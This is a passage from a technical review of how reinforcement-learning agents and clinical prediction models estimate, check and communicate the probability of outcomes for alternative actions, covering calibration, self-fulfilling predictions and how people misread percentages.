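*P* = *T*ₛ / *T*ₜ

where *T*ₜ is the number of times the agent has taken the action there and *T*ₛ is the number of those times that belonged to a successful episode. If the robot has gone right from room 1 on 40 occasions, and 34 of them were in episodes that ended at the table, the probability is 34/40, or 85%.

Cruz and colleagues give the memory requirement as states × actions × average episode length × number of episodes. With six rooms, three actions, 300 episodes and an assumed average length of ten steps, that makes 54,000 entries. Their published algorithm seems to need far less, because it starts a new list for every episode and otherwise keeps only two counts per state and action. Counting still fails when the state is a camera image, because the agent rarely sees exactly the same image twice.

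The researchers treat the counts as the benchmark for their other two methods because the counts come directly from experience. But the counts give observed-action probabilities, which the agent's progress in training can confound. Suppose an episode succeeds 20% of the time early in training and 90% of the time later, whichever of two actions the agent takes first. If the agent takes the first action 50 times early and 10 times late, the count gives 19/60, or 32%. If it takes the second action 10 times early and 50 times late, the count gives 47/60, or 78%. An action contrast would then show a 46-point difference between two equally good actions. Counting only recent episodes would reduce this problem but leave smaller samples.

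### Learning the probability alongside the Q-values

The learning-based method keeps a second table next to the Q-values, with one probability for each state and action. After every step, the agent updates the entry for what it has just done:

*P*(*s*, *a*) ← *P*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*φ* + *P*(*s′*, *a′*) − *P*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *s′* and *a′* are the next state and action, *φ* is 1 if the step completed the task and 0 otherwise, and *α* is the learning rate, 0.3 in these tests. If the current entry is 0.50 and the entry for the next state and action is 0.80, the new value is 0.50 + 0.3 × (0 + 0.80 − 0.50) = 0.59. When a step takes the robot to the table or off the floor, there is no next entry to add, so the current entry rises to 0.65 in the first case and falls to 0.35 in the second.

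This is the special case described above, in which success earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and there is no discounting. The method therefore estimates the probability of success, whatever rewards the designer uses to train the robot. It needs one extra number for each state-action pair, or 18 in the six-room task. However, a learning rate of 0.3 keeps the estimates unsteady, because the latest episode can move a value 30% of the way towards 0 or 1.

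With camera images, a second neural network has to replace the table. Portugal, Cruz and colleagues (2022) tried this on a car-racing game in *Analysis of Explainable Goal-Driven Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous Simulated Environment*, and the estimated probability stayed at 0.6 throughout training. They then trained the network on the game's discounted rewards instead of the success signal *φ* and mapped its output to the range from 0 to 1. The estimate rose to about 0.75. However, those rewards depend on speed and how much track the car covers, so the network had become a second Q-value estimator and its output was no longer the probability of finishing the lap.

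For the same task, a version of the third method gave 62%. Both figures are averages over all twelve possible actions, although the paper's sample explanations use them for single actions. Portugal and colleagues consider the learning-based figure the better estimate, but they report no rate of completed laps to compare it with. The extra network increased memory use only slightly, from 48.5 GB for the third method to 51.7 GB, summed over a 200-episode run.

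### Converting Q-values into probabilities

The introspection-based method stores nothing extra. It calculates the probability from the Q-value whenever somebody asks for it:

*P* ≈ (1 − *σ*) × (½ log₁₀(*Q*/*R*) + 1)

*R* is the total reward for completing the task, and *σ* is the chance that a move does not have its intended result. Results below 0 become 0, and results above 1 become 1. In a later user survey, Cruz and colleagues left out *σ* and reported that a Q-value of 0.621 gives a probability of 89.7%. With *R* = 1, the logarithm of 0.621 is −0.207, half of that is −0.103, and adding 1 gives 0.897.

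The derivation starts with the agent's distance from the reward. If the only reward comes at the end, the Q-value is roughly *R* × *γ*ⁿ, where *n* is the number of times the reward has been discounted. Solving for *n* gives log_γ(*Q*/*R*), which Cruz and colleagues call the estimated distance to the reward. They then rescale *n* into a base-10 logarithm, because that curve "fits the behavior of both previously introduced approaches". Halving the logarithm and adding 1 moves the results into a plausible range. The factor 1 − *σ* is the only part of the derivation that accounts for the chance of failure.

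A few simple cases show the effect. Here *σ* is 0, *γ* is 0.9, success pays 1 and failure pays nothing.

| Situation | True chance of success | Q-value | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain success, reward discounted 5 times | 100% | 0.59 | 88.6% |
| Certain success, reward discounted 20 times | 100% | 0.12 | 54.2% |
| Certain success, reward discounted 44 times | 100% | 0.01 | 0% |
| One step from the end, even odds | 50% | 0.50 | 84.9% |
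| One step from the end, poor odds | 10% | 0.10 | 50.0% |

Each additional discounting step lowers the estimate by 2.3 percentage points, so the estimate partly measures distance. It also depends on the training setting *γ*. If *γ* were 0.99, the estimate in the first row would be 98.9%, although the route would be no safer. When success really is uncertain, the formula greatly overstates low probabilities.

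The formula is also a problem for explanations that contrast actions, because its output rises with the Q-value and so ranks actions exactly as the agent does, apart from ties at 0% or 100%. For the two actions at the start of this section, it gives 88.6% to the one that always succeeds and 92.9% to the one that succeeds 80% of the time. A user might well want to know that the agent took a risk to save time, but an explanation built this way cannot show that.

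The formula also cannot have produced all the numbers for the island. Going east has a probability of 65.6% and a Q-value of −0.411, which the formula cannot use because negative numbers have no logarithm. Going south has a probability of 73.6% and a Q-value of 0.181, for which the formula would give 62.9% if the total reward is 1. Cruz and colleagues say they used both the memory-based and the introspection-based methods, so the island figures probably come from counting.

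### How closely the three methods agree

Cruz and colleagues compared the other two methods with the counts, first with reliable moves and then with a 10% chance that a move does not go as intended. The gaps in the table below are the square roots of their mean squared errors over training. The percentages for room 1 come from the version with unreliable moves, after 300 episodes.

| | Memory-based | Learning-based | Introspection-based |
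|---|---|---|---|
| Typical gap from the counts, starting room | – | 10–13 points | 7–10 points |
| Going right from room 1 (towards the table) | 86.9% | 93.8% | 85.9% |
| Going left from room 1 (off the floor) | 4.8% | 14.6% | 22.7% |

As a control, the researchers added 20% random noise to the counts, which produced a typical gap of 13 to 16 points. The learning-based method did barely better than this control, and slightly worse for one action. The introspection-based method came closest, but its curve had been shaped to match the other two methods, so its agreement with them is not an independent test. The starting room is also an easy test, because the two paths are symmetrical and all three actions have nearly the same probability.

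Room 1 is more informative because one of its actions is bad. Going left takes the robot off the floor 90% of the time, so its chance of success cannot exceed 10%. The estimate from the counts stays within that limit, but the estimates from the two methods that need fewer resources exceed it. The introspection formula would give 48.6% if applied to the average Q-value for going left, 0.1202. The published figure is lower, at 22.7%, presumably because the researchers converted each agent's Q-value separately and some of the results were cut off at 0. All three methods would give the right ranking to a user who asked "why not left?", but they would give very different ideas of how bad left is.

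### Stretching the formula to harder tasks

Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter (2022), in *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios*, later tried to extend the introspection-based method to tasks with penalties and tasks without an end. They trained a simulated drone to find a mailbox on a 40-metre square. Penalties made some Q-values negative, so they rescaled the values in each state before applying the formula, moving the lowest Q-value observed in that state close to 0 and the highest close to the maximum reward.

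This rescaling turns the highest value in every state into a probability of nearly 100%, even if the value was −50. Schroeter and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that never learned the task could still show high probabilities of success. Near one corner of the square, the drone's probabilities of success were 97% for going left and 88% for going right, although going right led towards the boundary and a penalty of 100. The researchers attribute the high values to an easy task in which a wrong move does not end the episode. The rescaling may also contribute, and it makes probabilities from different states impossible to compare.

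*Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Introspection in a Non-episodic Task* (Ayala, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) applied the formula to the arcade game Space Invaders. The researchers treated the game as a task without an end, so there was no total reward to divide by, and they used the largest single-step reward instead. The Q-values of the six actions lay between 6.85 and 7.15, which the formula turned into probabilities between 0.678 and 0.688. An explanation such as "I fired because that has a 68.8% chance, while moving left has 67.8%" would hardly explain anything, and the researchers doubted that the numbers could support counterfactual explanations.

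They suspect that a winning sequence can begin with any action, in which case the near-tie is real. But the logarithm would also shrink a real difference, since doubling a Q-value adds only 15 percentage points. The overall level of 68% means little. It implies that the largest reward is about 30 points, the value of a ship in the top row, but an occasional bonus ship is worth 200 points, and using that figure would give about 27%. The formula does not specify which event has a 68% chance. All nine trained agents could destroy the alien fleet.

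### A probability for each future step

More recent work has returned to learning the probability itself. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely an event is at each future step, up to a chosen limit. In its example, a simulated taxi must pick up and deliver a passenger before it runs out of fuel. Every move uses one unit of fuel, and traffic blocks one move in ten.

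The agent learns the chance of a drop-off within one step, within two steps, and so on, building each estimate on the previous one. Subtracting each estimate from the next gives the chance of a drop-off at a particular step. If the chance is 40% within nine steps and 65% within ten, the chance of a drop-off at the tenth step is 25%. A drop-off ends the episode, so it can happen only once, and adding the chances for all the steps gives the probability of a drop-off within the time limit. The agent can learn these values from exploratory behaviour, so they also cover actions its policy would not choose.

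The result contains information that a single percentage leaves out. With ten units of fuel, the taxi drives straight to the passenger and most likely finishes at step 9 or 10, but with nine units it refuels first and finishes after step 18. In another state, going south most likely leads to a drop-off at about step 7, but with a roughly even chance of running out of fuel just before then. Going east leads to the fuel station first. This lets a user see that the taxi is trading time against risk.

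Ruggeri and colleagues could calculate the exact probabilities because the taxi world is small and they knew its rules. The typical error for drop-offs was about one percentage point. The largest error was about 12 points for actions the policy chose and 44 points for actions it did not choose. An action contrast normally includes an unchosen action, so it is subject to these larger errors. Most errors were underestimates, which the researchers attribute to starting every value at zero. This could make an alternative that the agent rarely tries look worse than it is. The researchers suggest showing confidence intervals in future versions.

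### Simulated rollouts

With a simulator, a programmer can estimate the probability without any special learning method. A rollout is one simulated continuation from the present state:

1. Copy the current state into the simulator.
2. Force the first action, such as going south.
3. Let the agent's policy choose every later action until the task succeeds, fails or runs out of time.
4. Repeat many times and divide the successes by the number of runs.
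5. Do the same for the alternative action.

If 120 of 200 runs succeed, the estimate is 60%. Its standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 53% to 67%. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of almost 5 points, so 200 runs per action cannot reliably distinguish 60% from 55%. Reducing the standard error of one estimate to 1 point takes 2,400 runs. A display of "0%" after 200 failures should read "less than about 1.5%", because an action with a 1.5% chance of success would fail 200 times in a row about 5% of the time.

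Rollouts need a simulator that can start from any state, and many simulators cannot. The developers of EARL, a software library for counterfactual explanations presented in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, had to add this function to a simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme. Where no simulator exists, an agent can learn a model of its surroundings and run the rollouts inside it. Ruggeri and colleagues avoid this because small errors accumulate from step to step. Suppose a robot has a 98% chance of getting through each of 20 steps, but the learned model gives it 99%. The true chance of completing all 20 steps is 67%, but the model's estimate is 82%. Running more rollouts would reduce the random variation in that estimate without correcting the error.

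Saulières recommends that the field borrow from statistical model checking, which samples a system's behaviour to estimate how reliably the system meets a stated requirement. This method would suit outcome-probability explanations well because it requires an exact definition of the outcome before sampling begins.

### RACCER's use of probability

*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) uses rollouts to find input contrasts, so it is only indirect evidence about action contrasts. It searches for a sequence of moves that leads from the current state to one where the agent would choose another action. Earlier methods looked for states with similar features, but two similar states may be many moves apart.

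One of its test worlds is a small grid where the agent has to shoot a dragon. It can shoot only along a clear row or column, and trees that it cuts down may grow back. If the agent is moving up and a user asks when it would shoot, RACCER builds a tree of possible moves and scores each branch on three properties:

- **Reachability** is the number of moves needed, where fewer is better.
- **Fidelity** measures how likely the agent's own policy is to make those moves.
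- **Stochastic certainty** is the chance that the agent will really choose the requested action at the end, since a tree may have grown back in the meantime.

The program combines the three into a weighted score and shows the highest-scoring state in which the agent would choose the requested action. It estimates stochastic certainty by replaying the sequence and counting how often the agent chooses that action. Gajcin and Dusparic used only ten replays. At a true chance of 60%, the estimate has a standard error of 15 points, and even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a chance as low as 74%. Ten replays may be enough for choosing between candidates, but the estimate is too rough to show to a user.

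Gajcin and Dusparic also use "desired outcome" to mean that the agent chooses a particular action, such as shooting, not that it succeeds at the task. They did not test whether the agent wins, but a designer could do so with the same replays, which would then estimate an outcome probability.

By 2026, EARL offered the original search and two faster variants. One variant searches for future moves that would lead to a different decision, and the other searches for changes in the recent past. On the bike-sharing simulation, the original took about 191 seconds per explanation and the variants took 35 and 71 seconds. Even the fastest is slow for someone waiting to decide, but estimating outcome probabilities for two named actions needs no search and could be much quicker.

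### Who acts after the first move

All of these probabilities, like the island robot's 73.6%, assume that the agent itself keeps choosing the actions after the first one. They may not hold when the system only gives advice and a person does the rest.

Suppose a navigation system compares a short mountain road with a longer valley road. The automatic driver succeeds 95% of the time on the mountain road and 90% on the valley road, while a human driver would succeed 60% of the time on the mountain road and 85% on the valley road (the figures are invented). The system displays the automatic driver's probabilities, which are correct for that driver, and the action contrast calculated from them favors the mountain road. A human who follows this advice and then drives has made the worse choice.

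The six-room robot example shows how much the agent's skill can affect these probabilities. After 50 episodes with reliable moves, its counts gave probabilities of 70.5% for going right from the starting room and 48.1% for going left. The two paths are mirror images, so the 22-point gap reflects the robot's experience rather than the building. After 300 episodes the gap had closed.

The methods also make different assumptions about how the agent will behave later. Counting mixes results from every policy the agent has had since training began, while the learning-based method follows the agent's recent behaviour, including its random exploratory moves. This exploration is probably why the learned probabilities levelled off at about 90% in the version with reliable moves, where a robot that had stopped exploring could reach the table every time. If an operator switches exploration off before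 putting the robot to work, the figures from training will understate its chances of success.

Rollouts make the assumption explicit, because a programmer has to choose the policy that takes over after the first move. That policy could be a model of the user, built from records of how people with similar experience have continued from the same point. The resulting probability would estimate how likely an outcome is if the user makes the first move and then continues on their own, but it would be only as accurate as the model of the user.

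## Checking the probabilities before showing them

A patient with a stated 70% chance of survival may live or die, so a single case can't show that the probability is wrong. Developers therefore test for calibration by grouping many cases with similar stated probabilities and comparing those probabilities with how often the outcome occurred in each group.

### Stated and observed frequencies

Suppose a model has given survival probabilities to 1,000 patients (the figures are invented).

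| Stated probability | Patients | Survivors | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| 30% | 200 | 70 | 35% |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 70% | 200 | 130 | 65% |
| 90% | 200 | 160 | 80% |

The model's stated probabilities average 50% and half of the patients survived, so the probabilities are right on average. But the low ones are too low and the high ones are too high.

*Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* (2021) lists four standards of calibration. The loosest, calibration-in-the-large, requires only that the averages match, as they do here. Moderate calibration, which is what people usually mean by calibration, requires a match at every stated probability, and this model does not meet it. Strong calibration requires a match for every combination of patient characteristics, which few datasets are large enough to test.

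Weak calibration lies between the loosest standard and the moderate one. It requires an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, as *Risk prediction models for selection of lung cancer screening candidates* (2017) explains. Any other intercept means that the stated probabilities are generally too high or too low. The slope comes from regressing the outcomes on the log odds of the stated probabilities, where the odds of *p* are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). A slope below 1 means that the probabilities are too extreme. In the table, the intercept is 0 and the slope is about 0.65.

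The size of the groups matters too. With 200 patients, an observed frequency of 20% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the gap between 10% and 20% is unlikely to be due to chance. With 20 patients, the standard error would be about 9 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

If half of 1,000 patients survived, a model that gave every patient a 50% chance of survival would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish those likely to survive from those likely to die. Researchers therefore also measure this ability, called discrimination, usually with the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher stated probability of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) calls calibration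 "the Achilles heel of predictive analytics", and *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers assess it much less often than discrimination.

### The action nobody took

A patient's record contains the outcome of the treatment they received, but not the outcome they would have had with the alternative. An estimated probability can therefore be calibrated among past recipients of a treatment and still be wrong for the person now deciding whether to have it.

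In the invented hospital, a model that ignored severity would output the raw survival rates, 58% with treatment and 70% without. Both figures match the records exactly, but they make going without treatment look better when it is the worse option.

Randomised data from similar patients would expose the error. If chance decides who gets the treatment, the two groups are alike on average, and developers can compare each figure with the survival rate in its own group. They would observe 70% survival where the stated figure was 58%, and 55% where it was 70%. Inverse probability weighting allows much the same comparison with ordinary records, if there is no unmeasured confounder and positivity holds. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* (2024) applies weights to calibration, but it does so because its study design selects patients unevenly from a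 larger group, so it supports reweighting for treatment choices only by analogy.

Checking each action separately can also miss an error in the contrast. Suppose there are two equally large groups of patients (again invented):

| | Shown: treated / untreated | True: treated / untreated | Shown difference | True difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70% / 60% | 80% / 60% | 10 points | 20 points |
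| Group B | 70% / 50% | 60% / 50% | 20 points | 10 points |

Among all patients shown a 70% chance of survival with treatment, 70% would survive if treated, and the probabilities of survival without treatment are exactly right. The probabilities for both actions therefore pass the check, but the explanation shows each group the other group's benefit from treatment. To catch this error, developers need to group patients by the pair of probabilities they would see.

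### Predictions that come true because people act on them

*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) describes Chris, a hypothetical coma patient. Tests predict a poor outcome, doctors withdraw life support because of the prediction, and Chris dies. The prediction comes true whether or not Chris would have recovered with further treatment, so the doctors get no sign that they may have made a mistake. Mertens also argues that stating a probability does not make a forecast sound more tentative, because people are inclined to believe statistics. This is a philosophical argument, not a finding about users, but it suggests that "10% chance of survival" could be just as self-fulfilling as "poor outcome".

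Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when a prediction model can have this effect. In their example, a cancer centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients because of its side effects. A model predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and the centre decides to treat only patients with a good prognosis. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients it would have helped. With 100 patients of each kind and invented survival rates, the result might be:

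| Tumour | Model's figure | Survival when everybody was treated | Survival under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70% | 70% (still treated) |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40% | 20% (no longer treated) |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the difference between the groups has grown. Anyone who monitored only discrimination would think the model had improved.

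The proof covers a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature, doctors used to treat either everybody or nobody, the new rule treats only one of the two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment helps both groups and the clinic gives it only to the group with the better prognosis, the AUC cannot fall. The rule does harm if it takes a helpful treatment away from a group or gives a group a harmful one. These results do not depend on how well the model performed on past data, so a good validation study does not rule out harm.

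In this setting, a change in the AUC can mean opposite things:

| Who gets treatment now | Who got it before | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good prognosis | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |
| Good prognosis | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Poor prognosis | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Poor prognosis | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |

The last row includes a clinic that starts giving a preventive drug to people at high risk of a heart attack. If the drug works, fewer of them have the heart attacks that the model predicted, the two groups become more alike, and the AUC falls. The clinic might then withdraw a model that was saving lives. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' simulations, some harmful models had a steady or rising AUC even without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

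A calibration check would have revealed the problem in the radiotherapy example, where 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours survived instead of the predicted 40%. But good calibration doesn't show that a model has helped patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the same setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after a clinic starts using it has changed no outcomes. The predicted 40% matched survival under the old treatment, so it can also match survival under the new treatment only if the two survival rates are equal. This means that either the group's treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment made no difference to the group's survival.

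Retraining the model on the new records could stop the alarm. The model would then give a probability of 20% for fast-growing tumours. That figure would be calibrated, and it would seem to confirm that these patients have little to gain from treatment.

These results apply to models that give one figure per patient without specifying an action. A correct contrast between actions would give two figures, such as 40% with radiotherapy and 20% without. Both would stay correct when the centre changed its treatment rule, so the contrast could change decisions and remain calibrated. But once nobody with a fast-growing tumour receives radiotherapy, the 40% can no longer be checked against new records.

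Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model helps patients with a trial that gives randomly chosen caregivers access to it, then compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after the model is introduced is less reliable, because other policies may have changed at the same time.

### Uncertainty about the probability itself

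A stated 70% chance of survival may be based on 35 survivors among 50 similar patients or on 3,500 among 5,000. The 95% interval runs from about 57% to 83% with 50 patients and from 69% to 71% with 5,000. Reporting the interval next to the probability lets users tell these cases apart.

The difference in an action contrast needs its own interval. Among severe cases in the invented hospital, 200 of 400 treated patients survived, or 50% (45–55%), compared with 30 of 100 untreated patients, or 30% (21–39%). The difference is 20 percentage points, with an interval of about 10 to 30. For a complicated model, developers can draw many random samples from the records, refit the model to each and see how much the difference varies.

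Such intervals account only for chance variation in which patients are in the data. If a confounder such as frailty is unmeasured, the true difference could lie outside the interval no matter how many records there are. Developers can show this possible error separately by recalculating the figures with an assumed effect of frailty.

### Prediction sets for counterfactual decisions

A prediction set lists the outcomes that could plausibly follow an action. For a yes-or-no outcome such as survival, the set is usually {survives}, {dies} or {survives, dies}. It covers the outcome, not the probability, so it is not a confidence interval. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) gives each action its own set, so it provides direct evidence about comparing actions, but not about how people interpret the result.

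They assume a cautious decision-maker who finds the worst outcome in each action's set and picks the action whose worst outcome is best. Their main example is a shop deciding whether to email a customer, with these values for the possible results:

| | Customer visits the website | Customer does not visit |
|---|---|---|
| Send the email | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Do not send it | 0.25 | 0.40 |

If the set for sending is {visits}, the worst value is 0.90 and the shop should send the email. If the set also includes "does not visit", the worst value drops to 0.10 and not sending is better, because it is worth at least 0.25.

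Earlier methods made sure that each action's set of possible outcomes included the true outcome for, say, 90% of people. This is not enough when somebody uses the sets to choose an action. Suppose there are 100 patients and two drugs. Drug A's set is wrongly {survives} for ten patients, drug B's is wrongly {survives} for ten others, and every other set is {survives, dies}. Each drug's sets are right for 90% of patients. But the cautious rule prefers a drug whose set is {survives} to one whose set is {survives, dies}, so it chooses the drug with the wrong set for all 20 of these patients. The sets for the chosen drugs are therefore right for only 80% of patients.

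Zheng and Jin therefore require what they call policy-coupled coverage:

P(*Y*(*π*(*X*)) ∈ *C*(*X*, *π*(*X*))) ≥ 1 − *α*

Here *X* is the system's information about the person, *π*(*X*) is the action the cautious rule picks, *C* is the set for that action and *α* is the permitted error rate. With *α* at 10%, the outcome of the chosen action falls inside its set at least 90% of the time, so the outcome is at least as good as the worst one in the set at least that often. Zheng and Jin prove that no other rule gives a better worst-case guarantee if a decision-maker knows only that the sets have this coverage.

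Their method divides past records into three parts:

1. Use one part to train a model of the outcomes under each action.
2. Use another to settle which action the cautious rule will choose for each kind of person.
3. In the last part, keep only people who happened to receive the action that the rule would choose. Weight each by 1 ÷ their chance of receiving it, and adjust the sets until they reach the promised coverage.

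The guarantee holds even with a limited number of records and a poor outcome model, as long as the chances of receiving each action are known and new people resemble those in the records. Zheng and Jin tested the method on a randomised marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, two-thirds of whom received an email. Coverage stayed close to the target for permitted error rates from 2% to 20%. The method also guaranteed a higher average value than an older method that uses a single set for all actions.

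The guarantee holds on average over everyone, so sets that are always right for 90% of people and always wrong for the other 10% would satisfy it. In the email test, the set for customers chosen to receive an email was practically always {visits}, but the overall coverage does not show how often that set was right for those customers.

Prediction sets also discard information that a user may need. If survival is 70% with treatment and 55% without, a set that must be right for 90% of such patients has to be {survives, dies} for both options. A cautious doctor who cared only about survival would have no reason to prefer either option based on the sets, but the outcome probabilities show a 15-point advantage for treatment. Prediction sets are more useful as an addition to outcome probabilities than as a replacement.

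### Why a calibrated figure may still mislead its user

Users normally combine the system's probability with their own judgement. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) argue that perfect calibration can then prevent a rational user from making the best decisions. They call users rational if greater confidence, whether their own or the AI's, never makes them less willing to act.

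Their proof includes a small example, shown here with numbers filled in. Each percentage is the share of patients a treatment would help, and each of the six filled cells contains a sixth of all patients.

| Doctor's own confidence | AI says 40% | AI says 50% | AI says 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | – | – |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | – |
| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, because the average in each column equals the AI's figure for that column. The doctor's confidence is informative too, since the row averages rise from 20% to 50% and 60%. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the doctor should treat only the patients in the 80% cells, which would be the right decision for 80% of all patients. But when the AI's figure is 50%, that means treating if the doctor is moderately confident and not treating if the doctor is highly confident. A doctor who is rational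 in this sense would never do that, and can be right for at most 70% of patients.

The example is contrived, as Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge, but a single reversal of this kind is enough to cause a loss. Their definition of "rational" is also debatable, because a doctor who knew the whole table would do better by breaking the pattern. They argue that few people would discover such a pattern from experience.

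Their remedy is to align the AI's confidence with the user's. Under perfect alignment, the outcome is never less likely when both the user and the AI are more confident, and a rational user can then make the best decisions. The possible loss grows in proportion to any violations of this condition. One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, calibrating the AI separately at each level of the user's confidence. For the highly confident doctor, the figures in the table would become 80%, 20% and 80%, and the doctor could then treat everyone whose figure is above 50%. The system would have to ask for the doctor's own estimate before showing its figure.

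Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez found some support in existing data from 471 people who judged paintings, sarcasm, photographs of cities and incomes with AI help. People with AI help outperformed the AI alone only in the cities task, where alignment was best. The tasks also differed in many other ways, so the researchers called for an experiment.

### The card game

*Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes an experiment with 703 participants. In each of 24 rounds, the computer drew a card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed the drawn card's colour and stated how confident they were that it was red. They then saw the AI's probability of red and could change their answer. Each correct final guess earned a point, worth £0.12, and each wrong one lost a point.

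The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards participants saw. In the least aligned group, when a pile had more red cards than the AI's figure suggested, participants tended to see black ones, and vice versa. Their confidence therefore misled them when they might otherwise have corrected the AI. A fourth group saw cards with the same misleading bias, but the researchers had realigned its AI figures by multicalibration, using data from 302 of the participants.

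| Cards shown | AI's figures | Participants | Largest alignment error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Original | 99 | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Helpful bias | Original | 100 | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Misleading bias | Original | 102 | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Misleading bias | Realigned | 100 | 0.12 | 0.033 |

An alignment error of 0.20 means that red was 20 percentage points more common in some cases where both the participant and the AI were less confident of it than in others where both were more confident. Among the three groups with the original figures, the least aligned group had the lowest calibration error, so Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez would not have found the problem with an ordinary calibration check.

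In the two better-aligned groups, participants whose first guess was not the best one switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than in the least aligned group. Participants in those two groups who started with the best guess kept it 1 to 2 points less often.

The 15-point difference may not be due to alignment alone, because these groups saw different cards. The fairer comparison is between the two groups with the misleading bias, where realignment improved results by only about 2 points. There was strong evidence that realignment helped people keep a good first guess, but weak evidence that it helped them correct a bad one. The game also gives only indirect evidence about action contrasts, since guessing "red" does not change the colour of the card.

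Alignment may matter more when people use a system repeatedly. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows mathematically that alignment makes it easier to learn when to follow the AI. With four levels of user confidence and 13 possible AI figures, there are 52 combinations to learn. Under perfect alignment, the user needs to learn only four cut-offs, one for each level of confidence. In tests on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks, algorithms that looked for cut-offs learned faster on every task except the income task.

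That result assumes that the user always finds out what the right answer was. A doctor who withholds a treatment never learns whether it would have worked, and most comparisons between actions in medicine have the same problem. Corvelo Benz and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

### Checks in order

1. Compare the average stated probability with the overall frequency of the outcome. The model fails if its figures are generally too high or too low, which shows as an intercept other than 0.
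2. Compare them again within groups of similar stated probabilities. Low figures that are too low and high figures that are too high, or a slope below 1, mean that the model is overconfident.
3. Test each action's figure on randomised or reweighted data. If a figure matches the records of past recipients but not the reweighted ones, the model has confused the effect of the action with the reasons for choosing it.
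4. Group people by the pair of figures they would see. An error in the contrast shows as a gap between the stated and actual differences, even if each action passed on its own.
5. Calculate an interval for the difference. If it includes zero, the data do not reliably show which option is better.
6. If the system shows prediction sets, count how often the chosen action's set contains the outcome. A rate below the promised one means that the sets are too optimistic about the actions people choose.
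7. Ask users for their own estimates and repeat the calibration check at each level of confidence. Alignment has failed if the outcome is more common where both the user and the AI are less confident.
8. After launch, track who receives each action and what happens to them, preferably in a trial that gives only some staff access. Worse outcomes in a group that has lost a treatment are a sign of harm, even if the AUC has risen. If a group no longer receives an action at all, nobody can check its figure any more.

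## Wording and displaying the number

A probability can pass all of these checks and still mislead, because the user may not know what the percentage is a share of. Much of the evidence on this is indirect, because it comes from weather forecasts, drug risks and confidence displays rather than outcome-probability explanations.

### A percentage of what?

Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in five cities what that forecast means. They offered three answers:

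- It will rain tomorrow in 30% of the region.
- It will rain tomorrow for 30% of the time.
- It will rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow.

When meteorologists forecast a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, they mean that it will rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. Some people think it will rain in 30% of the area or for 30% of the time, which would make rain certain and leave only the place or the duration open. In a survey offering these three readings, about two-thirds of New Yorkers chose the meteorologists' meaning, but only a fifth to a third of people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan did. In all four of those cities, the most common answer was "30% of the time". Asked to explain the forecast in their own words, several people thought that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain. The psychologist Susan Joslyn described the same confusion with area and time among Americans in the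 University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009).

Familiarity with rain percentages helped people understand them only a little. Dutch forecasts had included these percentages since 1975, yet most people in Amsterdam misread them. The Dutch weather service's own website explained the percentage partly as the forecaster's certainty and partly as the number of regions that would get rain.

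The misreadings made little difference to whether people would take an umbrella. On average, those who chose "days" would take one at a 56% chance of rain, and those who chose "region" at 51%. The consequences can be more serious in medicine. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac, an antidepressant, gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Many thought this meant something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. He meant that three to five in every ten patients would have a problem, and patients seemed less anxious once he put it that way.

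The psychiatrist and his patients had different reference classes in mind, meaning different sets of cases that the percentage referred to. "This operation has a 65% chance of success" is ambiguous in the same way. The speaker may mean that 65 out of 100 similar patients recover, but a patient could take it to mean regaining 65% of normal movement or being free of pain on 65% of days.

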